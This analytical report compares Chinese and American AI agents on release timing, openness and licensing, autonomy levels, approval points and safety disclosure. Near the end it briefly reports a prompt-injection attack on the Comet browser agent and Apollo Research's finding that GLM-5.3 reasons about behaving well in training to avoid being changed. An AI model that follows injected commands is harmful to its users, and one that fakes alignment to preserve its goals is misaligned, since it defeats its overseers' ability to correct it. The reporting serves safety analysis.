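OpenClaw is a useful comparison because companies in both countries were reacting to the same outside event. The Chinese companies offered the public a hosted version sooner. Hosting an existing open-source program is much easier than training a new kind of agent, so this is evidence that they can release products quickly, not that they had the idea first.

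### The case that Chinese developers followed

US laboratories were first in three of the four groups. Seven Chinese agents followed a US laboratory's agent, by a median of 91 days if AutoGLM's lag is counted as six days, from its first release. The lags were longest in research and parallel agents, where the later developers could study a working product before finishing their own, and Moonshot cited one.

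Chinese companies also reached comparable ability later than OpenAI. ByteDance took 84 days to pass Operator's OSWorld score, and Moonshot took 138 to match OpenAI's research agent. Manus and Genspark, the two early exceptions with Chinese founders, both used American models for important parts of the work.

A lag of about three months is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI released Operator 93 days after Anthropic released computer use, and deep research 53 days after Google released its version. Few people would conclude from those dates alone that OpenAI had copied its American competitors. All these companies were reading the same research, and better models made the same products possible at about the same time.

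MiniMax started on a narrower agent about six months before launching its general one, and AutoGLM took 18 months to reach its first release. If those development times are typical, a product released one or two months after a rival's must have been well under way when the rival launched. The rival's launch may still have changed the later product's name, features or release date. A gap of 191 or 228 days would be long enough to develop a largely new product in response.

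### The case that they led or moved in parallel

The best evidence for parallel work is in screen control. AutoGLM and UI-TARS each appeared within a week of a major US release, and both had taken a long time to prepare. On phones, the Chinese developers were ahead of the US laboratories in the table, whose screen agents were for desktop computers and browsers. Staufer and colleagues found that Chinese screen agents were more often designed for phones and computers, rather than just the browser.

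Chinese companies also led in some forms of access. ByteDance published the weights of a capable screen agent while the leading American ones were available only as services, and Zhipu gave away a type of research agent that OpenAI charged for. MiniMax and Manus offered the public an agent with a full virtual computer before OpenAI did.

These firsts are real, but most concern how a company packaged or distributed an agent. The underlying methods usually had precedents. For example, both Chinese and American researchers had built phone agents before AutoGLM, and OpenAI had trained a research agent with end-to-end reinforcement learning before Moonshot described doing so. The dates suggest that screen agents developed in parallel in China and the US, that Chinese companies led on consumer agents with a virtual computer, and that they followed on research agents and parallel agents.

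### The lag in late 2026

Launch dates have become less informative because every large developer now offers most of these kinds of agent. The agents differ in how well they work. By late 2025, companies in both countries were competing over how long an agent could keep working on its own. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder as examples.

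The gap was already small for some tasks in spring 2026. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that on 26 April, Kimi K2.6 had a rating of 1,529 on a leaderboard where people compare websites without knowing which models built them. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,565 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had 1,534. Under the usual Elo formula, K2.6 would win about 45% of comparisons with Opus 4.7.

In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's overall lag at "just a few months", down from as much as five years. The article doesn't explain how it measured this, but Kimi K3's results that month are consistent with a short lag. On realistic office tasks, K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that high test scores may not reflect everything a model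 has learned. If she is right, the lag in everyday work could be longer than the scores suggest.

Alibaba's screen agent, Qwen-UI-Agent, roughly matched in August the OSWorld-Verified score that H Company's Holo3 had reached by April. This suggests it was at least four months behind the best published result on desktops. On phones, it scored higher than the American models in Alibaba's own comparison.

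The lag varies by task in the newest results too. In November, Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, so there may be almost no lag on some programming tasks. A few months is still the best estimate for general agent work. US laboratories are probably behind on agents that operate Chinese phone apps.

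## Openness: weights, code and products

ByteDance announced UI-TARS-1.5 as open source in April 2025, but the version people could download was not the one with the best scores. "Open" can describe any of four parts of an agent:

- **Weights** are the model's trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and train it further.
- **Harness code** includes rules such as which actions need the user's confirmation, and a developer who has the code can change them.
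- **Training method and data** are what other researchers need to reproduce a model or check how it learned.
- **The product** is the service a customer uses, with its servers, accounts and interface.

The table below divides the six families and the main US agents in this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are downloadable models, separate from the ones behind the companies' main products.

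| Developer | Weights | Harness code | Training method and data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | early UI-TARS models open, UI-TARS-2 closed | UI-TARS Desktop and Agent TARS open | methods published in detail | Doubao phone assistant closed |
| Zhipu | AutoGLM-Phone-9B and GLM-5.2 open | phone harness open | methods published in detail | cloud phone closed |
| Moonshot | K2 to K3.1 Pro open | some tools open | reports on several models, K3's data undisclosed | closed |
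| MiniMax | M2 and M3 open | closed, with some open-source parts | M2 methods published in detail | closed |
| Alibaba | many open, Qwen-UI-Agent and Qwen4-Max closed | Mobile-Agent open | detailed for screen agents, little for Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen app closed |
| Genspark | mostly other companies' models | closed, except GenOffice | outline only | closed |
| OpenAI | GPT closed, gpt-oss open | Codex open, ChatGPT agent closed | outline only | closed |
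| Anthropic | closed | Claude Code closed | outline only | closed |
| Google | Gemini closed, Gemma open | Gemini CLI open | outline only | closed |

A company may publish only some parts of its work. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* explains the agent's commands, training environments and rewards at length, but Alibaba did not release the model with it. For Qwen3.8-Max, a general model from August 2026, Alibaba published weights without a technical report, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

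### What the licences require

Some open-weight licences restrict large businesses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, the most permissive here, let people use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents.

| Model | Licence | Extra conditions for large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | MIT (Apache 2.0 for the code) | none |
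| UI-TARS-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Apache 2.0 | none |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | none |
| Kimi K2, K2.5 and K2.6 | modified MIT | display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | the same, plus an agreement for many hosting businesses |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | credit at the same thresholds, plus an agreement for hosting businesses and coding assistants above $50 million a year |

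ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-7B-SFT* and Voxel51's *ByteDance-Seed/UI-TARS-1.5-7B* give the licence terms for the two UI-TARS models. MiniMax calls M2 open source and explains how to run it locally, but its presentation of the model doesn't state the licence terms. A business would need to check the licence file for the version it wants.

The display rule can apply to fairly young companies. Genspark's annualised revenue of $250 million is about $20.8 million a month, just over Moonshot's threshold. The rule also covers modified versions of Kimi K2, so if Genspark still uses the research model it adapted from Kimi K2 in a product earning that much, it has to display "Kimi K2" in that product.

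Moonshot went further with K3. Its licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If a company or its affiliate runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3. The full terms from Moonshot AI would apply to four imaginary users like this:

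- A hospital runs K3 on its own servers for its staff. Internal use is exempt, so it has no extra obligations.
- A start-up sells an agent that makes slides with K3 and earns $3 million a month. It doesn't need an agreement, because its customers get a finished product rather than access to the model.
- The start-up grows to $25 million a month. It now has to display "Kimi K3" prominently.
- A cloud company with $500 million in annual revenue wants to sell access to K3. It needs an agreement, even if it expects to earn very little from this model.

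The cloud company would also need an agreement to sell a slide-making agent like the start-up's, because its hosting business makes the rule apply to all its commercial uses of K3.

Meta, a US company, sets a similar condition in its Llama licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a commercial agreement, as The Indian Express notes in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. But few companies have that many users, while almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds Moonshot's revenue limit. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

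### Which weights are available

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so articles written between those dates correctly describe the weights as only promised. Moonshot also offered the newer K3.1 Pro through its own services first and published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

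UI-TARS-2's weights are almost certainly not public. ByteDance's project page for *UI-TARS* may have caused confusion by announcing the "release" of UI-TARS-2, but it links only to a report and demonstrations. By contrast, the page says that ByteDance open-sourced UI-TARS-1.5-7B. In January 2026, *EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on another screen agent, listed UI-TARS-2 among closed models. A reader asked on the Hugging Face page for the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* whether the model would become open source, and nobody had answered by July 2026.

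ByteDance had already held back the best version of UI-TARS-1.5, though researchers could request it by email. The released 7-billion-parameter version had a lower OSWorld score and, according to ByteDance, was also worse at locating small elements in professional software, scoring 49.6% against the best version's 61.6%. ByteDance also said it had not optimised the smaller model for games, which were a large part of the original announcement.

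The two versions are easy to confuse because they share a name. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on a newer screen agent, gives UI-TARS-1.5-7B a score of 42.1% on a test of Windows tasks. ByteDance's project page lists the same score for the full model, so *UI-Mate* probably credits the public model with the withheld model's result.

Alibaba releases more of its screen models, but usually not the largest or newest. Its MAI-UI family, the predecessor of Qwen-UI-Agent, ranges from 2 to 235 billion parameters, but Alibaba's *MAI-UI* lists only the 2- and 8-billion versions as open. *Alibaba Tongyi Lab Open Sources GUI-Owl-1.5 and Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) describes a broader release in March, with six model sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. In August, eesel AI's *Qwen-UI-Agent alternatives* found no downloadable version of Qwen-UI-Agent and no paid access for developers. The project's GitHub page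 had an Apache 2.0 licence but no model.

Open weights don't include the finished agent either. OK Computer and MiniMax Agent are closed platforms, although the models behind them, Kimi K2 and M2, are open. Someone who downloads K2 can have it write a slide deck, but has to supply the virtual computer, the web search and the code that exports the slides. Zhipu released the most complete package of the six for its phone agent, with a model, the harness, an Android connection layer and demonstrations for more than 50 apps, but the open version is not the cloud phone that Zhipu's customers use.

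### What outsiders can do with the weights

The best evidence that open weights are useful is what other developers have built from them. EvoCUA is an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that outside developers trained further on automatically generated computer tasks. The training raised its score on OSWorld-Verified from 41.0% to 56.7%, even though its limit of 50 steps was half the original's. EvoCUA also beat UI-TARS-2, a model ByteDance had kept closed, which scored 53.1%.

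UI-Mate's developers got similar results on the Windows test. Their training raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.1% to 66.2%, close to Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.3% and GPT-5.5 at 70.4%. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 37.5% to 61.7%. Neither group needed Alibaba's original training data, but both needed their own tasks and a lot of computing power.

The largest models are much harder to use this way. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Just holding them in memory would take 20 of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors common in data centres. UI-TARS-1.5-7B needs only about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

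Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and the licence lets Moonshot decide which large hosts may sell it. Hosts normally compete to offer an open model more cheaply. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers of K3 on the model marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These prices suggest that open weights do not automatically make a model cheaper, though one day's prices don't prove that the licence prevents competition.

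Outsiders also can't check what data K3 was trained on. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report and some of its software for running the model and for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). But NVIDIA notes that Moonshot, in its description of the model, doesn't identify the training datasets or explain how it collected them. Moonshot had disclosed even less about K2.6, revealing neither the training data nor the methods, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*.

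### The American side

US laboratories are more open about harnesses than about their best models. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that seven had an open harness, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and ByteDance's Agent TARS. Codex and Gemini CLI are programs that let a model edit files and run commands on a user's computer. A developer can read and change the code that controls how Codex asks for permission, but the GPT models it normally uses run on OpenAI's servers.

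OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license in August 2025. It had trained both models to use tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter, so a developer could combine either with an open harness to build an agent entirely from American parts. Developers could also use Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron models for this. But unlike Moonshot, OpenAI and Google have not published the weights of their flagship models.

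In July 2026 US companies published a letter urging Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. Its signatories doubled to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google, but not Amazon or Anthropic, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. OpenAI and Google can support the right to publish weights while keeping their own best models closed.

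### Why companies publish their weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Developers could then try the models without a contract, and many began using them for programming. That brought Moonshot attention abroad and feedback it would otherwise have had to pay for.

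Open weights also help with two problems Chinese start-ups face when selling access themselves. Some foreign customers won't send confidential data to servers that a Chinese company controls, but they may run the same model on their own machines or use a local host. Zhipu's AutoGLM team also gave privacy as a reason for its open release. Moonshot, meanwhile, has too few processors to meet demand and had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3. Other hosts can serve the customers it can't, and the K3 licence lets Moonshot ask for a share of their revenue.

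Alibaba has less need for other companies to host its models because it runs China's leading cloud business. A closed model gives customers a reason to use that cloud, and the smaller open models introduce developers to Qwen. Competition probably explains why Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max. It announced the model just after K3's launch, when Moonshot had promised K3's weights but not yet released them. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests Alibaba wanted to disrupt Moonshot's momentum.

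The licence term that lets Moonshot collect revenue from hosts also makes K3 easier for the US government to restrict. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that US courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a business transaction, which the government could try to block under its rules on technology from "foreign adversaries" or forbid by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

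### What users gain and lose in safety

A company that runs an open agent on its own machines can keep its documents and screenshots away from the developer. It can also test a fixed version and then rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Even customers who use a hosting provider can choose one that doesn't retain their data.

However, users who run their own copy of an agent lose the protections of a hosted service. The developer of a hosted agent can watch for misuse, suspend an account or fix a dangerous fault for everyone at once, but it can't do this for copies on other people's computers. Anyone with the harness code can also remove a confirmation step.

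ByteDance warned on the project page for UI-TARS-1.5 that the model could get past captchas and that people might use it for unauthorised access. It said that "extensive internal safety evaluations are underway" to reduce this risk. But the smaller version was already public, and ByteDance could not have recalled it if the evaluations had gone badly.

K3 scored far below the leading models in an independent British test of cyber capabilities, The Decoder reports. That makes its release less dangerous than its high scores on other tests might suggest. But a screen agent doesn't need advanced hacking skills to send spam or misuse an account that is already logged in.

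### Are the flagships closing?

Alibaba's policy changed twice in 2026. It had long sold its largest models, the Max line, only as a service while releasing the weights of smaller ones. On 13 August it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first downloadable Max model, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. In November it released Qwen4-Max as a closed model.

Even the August release was only partly open. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video, but the downloadable version handles only text. Alibaba had trained the model to check its work visually, for instance by inspecting a web page it had just built. The downloadable version can't do this or operate a screen from screenshots. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B kept its full capabilities and has a simpler licence, so it is the better choice for building an open screen agent.

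ByteDance has also become less open: it published weights for the first two UI-TARS models but not for UI-TARS-2. Moonshot still publishes the weights of its flagship models, though it now keeps each model exclusive for a short time first and places more requirements on large hosts. Alibaba and ByteDance now keep their best models closed, but Chinese companies as a group are not doing the same.

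## Autonomy: how much the agents do without a person

"Autonomy" can mean permission, which is what an agent may do without asking, or endurance, which is how long it can work before it fails or needs help. The two are easy to confuse because both reduce the time a person spends supervising, but an agent can have one without the other. A browser agent that never asks for permission may fail after ten clicks, and a programming agent that could work overnight may be instructed to ask before changing any file.

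A developer can change an agent's permissions with a software update, but getting it to work longer without help takes training. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) accordingly treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and where it operates.

### Five levels of permission

Their scale names each level after the user's role. The examples here all involve making slides for a sales report.

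| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | operator | The user makes the slides and asks the agent for one chart. |
| L2 | collaborator | The user writes the text while the agent makes the charts, and they plan the work together. |
| L3 | consultant | The agent plans and makes all the slides, and asks the user which customers matter most. |
| L4 | approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password for the sales database. |
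| L5 | observer | The agent makes and emails the slides every Monday, and the user can only watch. |

The border between L3 and L4 is the hardest to draw, because the agent does most of the work at both levels. The user still shapes the result at L3 but mainly removes obstacles at L4. The scale also doesn't measure quality, so an agent that emails a weekly report without asking is at L5 even if the report is wrong.

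### How the AI Agent Index rated the agents

Staufer and colleagues applied this scale in the AI Agent Index. They began with 95 candidates, including Genspark's Super Agent, and kept 30. For each, they filled in 45 fields, from price to emergency stop, using only public information up to 31 December 2025. They opened accounts and looked at demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion.

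The ratings therefore describe how a product appears to work. For example, AutoGLM's L4 rating is based on a demonstration video, according to the AI Agent Index.

| Agent | Developer's country | Type in the Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM | China | chat | L4 |
| OK Computer | China | chat | L3 |
| MiniMax Agent | China | chat | L3 |
| Mobile-Agent | China | browser | L4 to L5 |
| UI-TARS Desktop | China | browser | L4 to L5 (range for browser agents) |
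| ChatGPT agent | US | chat | L2 to L4 |
| Claude Code | US | chat | L1 to L4 |
| Perplexity's Comet | US | browser | L4 to L5 |

The two Chinese browser agents have the least certain ratings. For Mobile-Agent, the AI Agent Index notes that information was limited and that the researchers could judge only from a demonstration. The Index's website lists UI-TARS Desktop as a browser agent, a type it places at L4 to L5, but the paper by Staufer and colleagues instead lists Agent TARS, ByteDance's other program. Agents can also fall outside the range for their type. The website puts chat agents at L1 to L3, but three of those in the table reach L4.

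### Did Chinese developers give their agents more freedom?

At first sight, the ratings suggest that the Chinese agents do more without a person. None of them is rated below L3, while Claude Code's range starts at L1 and ChatGPT agent's at L2.

Much of this difference comes from what the researchers chose to rate. Claude Code's range covers several modes, from plan mode, where it works much like a chatbot, to automatic approval, where it can take many steps without asking. OK Computer is only one mode of the Kimi app. A rating for the whole app would also have started at L1, because it includes ordinary chat.

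Comparing the top of each range is fairer. Two of the three Chinese chat agents reach L3 and the third reaches L4, while both American ones reach L4. Browser agents from both countries go up to L5. The type of product therefore explains the ratings better than the country, and if anything the American chat agents had slightly more autonomy.

This is weak evidence either way, because five Chinese agents are too few to reveal a moderate difference. Any gap between the countries could also partly reflect how different people applied the scale, because one researcher, Yawen Duan, led the work on the Chinese agents.

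Genspark has no rating, but it would probably be L3 or L4, because in its San Diego demonstration Super Agent phoned restaurants without the user on the line.

### Where the agents stop and ask

A single autonomy level doesn't show which actions need the user's approval. Logins, payments and publishing matter most, since mistakes there can expose an account, cost money or embarrass the user.

Most of these agents involve the user in payments. AutoGLM needs the user's input, and ChatGPT agent needs approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Alibaba's Qwen app also asks for confirmation, although Taobao's version can buy later without asking again if the user has set a target price. The exception is Comet, an American agent, which works by itself once it has its instructions. Staufer and colleagues found no way for the user to take part until it finishes.

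AutoGLM lets the user take over the cloud computer to type login passwords. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that stop only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. ChatGPT agent is one of five agents with a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions as they happen.

The Chinese agents differ most on publishing. AutoGLM lets the user decide whether to release a blog post. MiniMax Agent puts the websites it makes online as part of the job, and the AI Agent Index lists no separate approval step for this. Users control it mainly through the instructions they give when it stops at the end of each turn. OK Computer can also put a site online, and the only user input listed in its Index entry is feedback in reply to the agent's questions. So MiniMax Agent and OK Computer, both at L3, may publish something that AutoGLM, at L4, would ask about first. The autonomy level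 reflects who directs the work overall, so it is a poor guide to any particular risk.

The dangerous actions in programming are different, so by default Claude Code needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started.

The researchers found neither approval rules nor a stop button for Mobile-Agent. It was one of four agents in the Index without a documented way to stop them, and the other three were business products from the United States and Germany. The gap is less surprising because Mobile-Agent was an open research project rather than a finished consumer product. Alibaba's newer Qwen-UI-Agent stops before making payments or deleting data.

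Approval points also limit the damage if someone hijacks the agent. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could make Comet follow an attacker's commands, a technique called prompt injection. If an agent must ask before paying, the user has a chance to notice the attack.

### Permissions that the user may not notice

An agent that asks before every purchase may still be able to read far more than the purchase requires. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six smartphones with built-in agents. Like AutoGLM's first phone app, the agents used accessibility permissions to read whatever was on the screen and to tap and swipe without notifying the user. They could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched the permission off when the task ended, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

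The Doubao phone raised similar worries. In a widely shared video, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Sacks reports that Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay also blocked the phone, and that critics in China called its agent a burglar.

The same dispute exists in the United States, where Amazon took legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent while shopping. The Index found no evidence that AutoGLM identifies itself to websites either. ChatGPT agent was the only one of the Index's 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site check where they came from.

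Chinese authorities began to set expectations on 8 May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, issued guidance on agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*. The guidance separates decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and have the final say, according to the summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

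On a phone, typing a password might belong in the first group, making a payment in the second and scrolling through a menu in the third. An L5 agent, which gives the user no way to step in, would be hard to reconcile with the user's final say.

Two narrower documents followed. On 1 July a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*. On 24 August China's state-backed payment association published rules for payments by agents, including a "know your agent" mechanism. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes them as the country's first industry guidelines of this kind, meant to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions. All three documents came after the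 Index's cut-off, so its ratings don't reflect any changes companies made in response.

### How long developers say their agents can work

Claims about endurance are hard to compare, because companies count in different units:

| Agent or model | Time | Tool calls | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK Computer | "tens of minutes" | not given | unknown |
| GLM-5.1, speeding up a database | not given | over 6,000 | unknown |
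| Kimi K2.6, speeding up a model on a Mac | 12 hours | over 4,000 | over 330 |
| MiniMax M3, speeding up a chip calculation | 24 hours | 1,959 | 82 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | up to 35 hours | over 1,000 | about 29 |
| Kimi K3, designing a chip | 48 hours | not given | unknown |

Hours are a poor measure of work, because they include time spent waiting for programs to finish. K2.6 made a tool call about every 11 seconds in its 12-hour run. Qwen3.7-Max made one about every two minutes over 35 hours, if Alibaba's two figures describe the same run. Qwen's run was about three times as long, but that doesn't mean it achieved three times as much. Its lower rate of calls doesn't make it worse either, since those calls may have started longer calculations.

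Tool calls are a better unit but still imperfect, because a call can be anything from reading a file to running an experiment. The 4,000 steps that Moonshot advertises for a K2.6 swarm are an even weaker measure of how long an agent can keep working, because the sub-agents apparently divide the steps among themselves.

Errors compound, so an agent must be able to recover from mistakes to complete runs of thousands of calls. An agent that couldn't recover would have an even chance of completing 4,000 calls only if it averaged one mistake in about 5,800. No model is that accurate at individual actions. The long runs were possible because the agents could test their work and undo changes that made it worse.

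That also explains why most of the record runs involve programming. A phone agent, by contrast, can't always take back a message it sent to the wrong person. The figures come from jobs with a built-in check and from runs that developers chose to publish, so they don't show how often an ordinary user could leave an agent alone for a day.

### Chinese and American models on one scale

Independent tests avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need, so an agent that spends ten hours on a one-hour job gets no extra credit.

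Such measurements are becoming less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A test can't distinguish between two models that both complete nearly all of its tasks, and longer tasks cost more to write and to time with human experts.

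The best comparison across countries comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A Mozilla report in September estimated the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

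In December, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that general tests over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models months behind. Qian argues that Americans overrate China's position because they count other advantages that matter little for the most advanced models.

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the national gap for late 2026, but the British and Mozilla figures cover only open-weight models. They could overstate the gap because they leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. They also cover general models, not finished products such as AutoGLM's cloud phone or the Doubao assistant.

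The effect of a lag this size on endurance depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every six months, and the leading American model can handle eight-hour tasks. A model four months behind would then handle tasks of about five hours, and one seven months behind about three and a half. The Chinese model would still be useful for most jobs in a working day, but people would have to divide the longest ones or check its work on them more often.

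Results can differ considerably between tests. NDTV reports that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so. Arena's ratings come from people comparing answers, so they favor output that looks good at the end of a short exchange. On Artificial Analysis's test of realistic office work, K3 was behind two American models. The office test is more relevant for judging whether an agent can work unsupervised.

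Scores on a shared benchmark can be misleading if the agents have different limits. In now outdated results from July 2025 on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, OpenAI's computer-use model completed 30.5% of desktop tasks with up to 100 steps, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 vision model completed 27.8% with only 15.

AndroidWorld, the older standard test for phone agents, is no longer useful because recent agents complete over 90% of it. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure and introduces a replacement test, which includes tasks that require the agent to interact with the user. These tasks test whether the agent recognises when it lacks information and asks for it, which a simple success rate misses. An agent that guesses may finish sooner but order the wrong thing. Kong works at Alibaba, whose own agents have since scored well on MobileWorld, so the test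 isn't an independent comparison of the two countries.

### What developers disclose about safety

More autonomous agents need stronger evidence of safety, but most developers publish little. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. All four are American: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

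Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the five China-incorporated developers, Zhipu, had published a safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25 agents. Zhipu's documents are fairly modest, consisting of a statement of principles for its developer platform and a page on content safety. They are not equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties how a model is handled to how dangerous its abilities are. Alibaba's entry names a research centre for AI governance, which apparently didn't count as a framework.

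The Index also has eight fields on safety. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them:

- protections against harmful actions
- isolation of the agent from other systems
- the types of risk the developer examined
- the developer's own safety results
- tests by outsiders
- benchmark results
- rewards for people who report security faults
- known incidents

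Claude Code had information in all eight fields. Moonshot and Manus had the fewest, with one each. Moonshot's only entry was in the benchmark field and contained only demonstrations, so the company had disclosed nothing specifically about OK Computer's safety.

AutoGLM arguably belongs in last place with them, because its benchmark scores are the only positive information about it. In two other fields, the researchers noted that Zhipu's papers don't mention risk evaluation, which may be why the total counts those fields as filled.

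The count is also a rough measure because an empty incidents field lowers the total, even though it may mean that nothing has gone wrong. Claude Code's complete record includes an espionage campaign in which attackers used it. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or security concerns, and none were from the five China-incorporated developers. Those developers' agents may have been safer, or outside researchers may have examined them less.

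Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents available only in Mandarin, which makes it less likely that the study missed a publication, but this check can't reveal internal work. Zhipu's entry lists government registrations for its algorithms and its chat model. Chinese law requires these registrations from companies that offer AI chat to the public, so the others probably have them too. But registration mainly concerns the model and its content, and isn't evidence that anyone has tested an agent's actions.

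Poor disclosure is also common outside China. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing. Comet had the highest autonomy rating but no published safety evaluation of the agent. The clearest divide in disclosure is between the largest American laboratories and all other companies, including the Chinese ones and many American ones.

Some Chinese developers have disclosed more since the Index's cut-off, though these disclosures don't replace test results. ByteDance described graded limits for its phone assistant in September 2026. Moonshot warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions, which is more useful to a developer than anything in the Index's safety fields for OK Computer.

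### Safety tests by outsiders

Outsiders have begun to test the models behind these agents. The British test of K3's cyber abilities, for example, examined the harm someone could deliberately do with the model, not whether K3 stays within a user's instructions.

In October 2026, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed Zhipu wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model might behave well in training to avoid being changed.

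The report concerns one model, so it can't show whether Chinese models do this more than American ones. But it affects how far users should rely on approval points. In Zhipu's open phone agent, the handover at a login page happens only if the model initiates it, so that safeguard depends on the model's training having worked. If a harness instead blocks every payment until the user confirms it, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's goals, provided that the harness can recognise a payment and the model can't get around the block.

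## Reliance on Western models

An agent maker can rely on a Western model in four ways, which differ most in what happens if the supplier cuts the maker off:

- It can run its agent on the model. The harness sends the model requests during every task, so the agent stops working if the supplier closes the account.
- It can start from the model's weights and train them further. It keeps its copy if the supplier withdraws the model, but may not get the next version.
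- It can train its own model on the Western model's outputs, which is distillation. The finished model works without the Western one, but its successor may be harder to make.
- It can copy the model's interface, the format for sending requests and receiving tool calls, so that tools written for the Western model also work with its own. The supplier then has nothing to switch off.

| Family | Runs on a Western model | Starts from Western weights | Trained on Western outputs | Works in a Western harness |
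|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | no, though Agent TARS can use Claude or GPT-4o | no | in part: GPT-4o graded some training tasks | OpenClaw |
| AutoGLM | no | none known | alleged for Zhipu's GLM models | OpenClaw |
| Kimi | officially no, but Anthropic alleges that Claude answered some requests | none known | alleged, and denied as the source of K3's gains | OpenClaw |
| MiniMax Agent | not since October 2025, unknown before | none known | alleged | OpenClaw and OpenCode |
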